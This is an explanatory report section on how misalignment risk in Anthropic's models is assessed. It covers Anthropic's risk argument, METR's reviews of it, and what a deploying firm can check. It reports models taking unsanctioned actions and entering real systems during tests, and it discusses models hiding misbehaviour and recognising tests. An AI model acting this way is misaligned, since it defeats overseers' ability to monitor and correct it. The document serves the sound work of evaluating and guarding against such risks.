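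The section covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, as of 15 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data. Anthropic rates the risk as "low", up from "very low" in February. According to SiliconANGLE, the company attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

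Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds. For each, it considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it could do, and whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|
| Already observed | It does little expected harm, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | It is very unlikely to exist, though safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it does |
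| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | It does little expected harm, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe |

Several kinds of evidence support these claims. Anthropic saw no severe, widespread misalignment in earlier models it had trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to see. Anthropic also reviewed the two models' training and tested their behaviour. For safeguards, it argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, that it would make some of them where the company is watching, and that staff would catch at least one and respond.

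Much of this depends on the claim that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If a model could hide its misbehaviour, seeing none would be weak evidence that it behaves well. Anthropic acknowledges this as a limitation of its argument. It also accepts that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain situations might be harder to find.

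Two parts of the argument seem weaker than the rest. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe and judges that they are enough, largely on the grounds that it thought hard and found no others. It also had not yet examined the records of an incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

### METR's review

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published in October by three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently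 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's argument without investigating its systems.

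METR had previously agreed with one of Anthropic's conclusions while rejecting much of the case for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR found too small and too coarse to show much. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

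The invented firm could make the same mistake. If its agent has lost no money in six months, the finance manager may be right that the risk is low. But if the agent has lost nothing because no fraudster has tried, its record doesn't show what will happen when one does.

The argument that a model is too limited to pose much risk also stops working as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because the model had limited capabilities. In June 2026, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these were too few and too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

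In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The risk from automated research is separate from misalignment risk but depends on some of the same abilities. Anthropic has updated its most powerful models since then, so the October agreement about the July models does not automatically apply to the current ones.

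At the invented firm, "the agent would never work out how to reach the backups" is an argument of this kind, and it needs a date. A rule in the payment system that blocks unconfirmed accounts lasts longer, because it protects the firm just as well after a model update unless the new model can break into the payment system.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

A reviewer may need material that a developer won't publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access than for the October review. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions from the evidence.

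Readers therefore have to trust the reviewer, and some don't. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. The October review is some evidence against the view that METR merely approves what it receives. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the harshest judgements appeared in public. This veto is still a serious weakness, because the public might not learn of a review that a developer had stopped.

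Preparing for outside review can also uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set containing a fourth case. In a wider search that no customer could have done, the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

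METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It calls for clearer standards on what assessors and the public are shown. Such standards would also help buyers, who need to know what the reviewer could examine when they read a favourable review.

### What an ordinary deployer can check

The hypothetical firm can check nearly everything on its own side without access to the model's internals. It can inspect the agent's permissions, try to make a payment above the limit, restore a backup, stage a forged invoice, read the logs and test whether the manager refuses a bad email.

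The firm can't find out whether someone corrupted the model's training data or planted a backdoor. It also can't see how the model behaves for other customers, or be sure that the model treats a staged invoice like a real one. If the vendor hosts the model, the firm may not know when the model has changed. The firm's case for running the agent should therefore depend as little as possible on the model behaving well. The rule on confirmed accounts meets that standard, but email approval meets it only if the manager reads the emails.

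For the rest, the firm depends on the developer, and it should ask for:

- notice before the model changes, and enough time on the old version to test the new one
- hijacking results that state how many attempts the attackers had and which safeguards were on
- results from tests without an attacker, including signs that the model recognised them
- prompt warning of serious incidents involving the same model
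- logs that identify the model version, the tools it called and the material it retrieved
- a statement of what any outside reviewer saw, and what the developer removed before publication

The joint guidance already asks developers to provide detailed logs by default and a way to return to an earlier version. A manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers can't force a large AI company to supply the rest, but it can choose a vendor that does. If no vendor will promise notice of model changes, the firm can run 50 test invoices through the agent every Monday. Each run would almost certainly reveal a new fault that affects one invoice in ten, but would usually miss a fault that affects one in 200.
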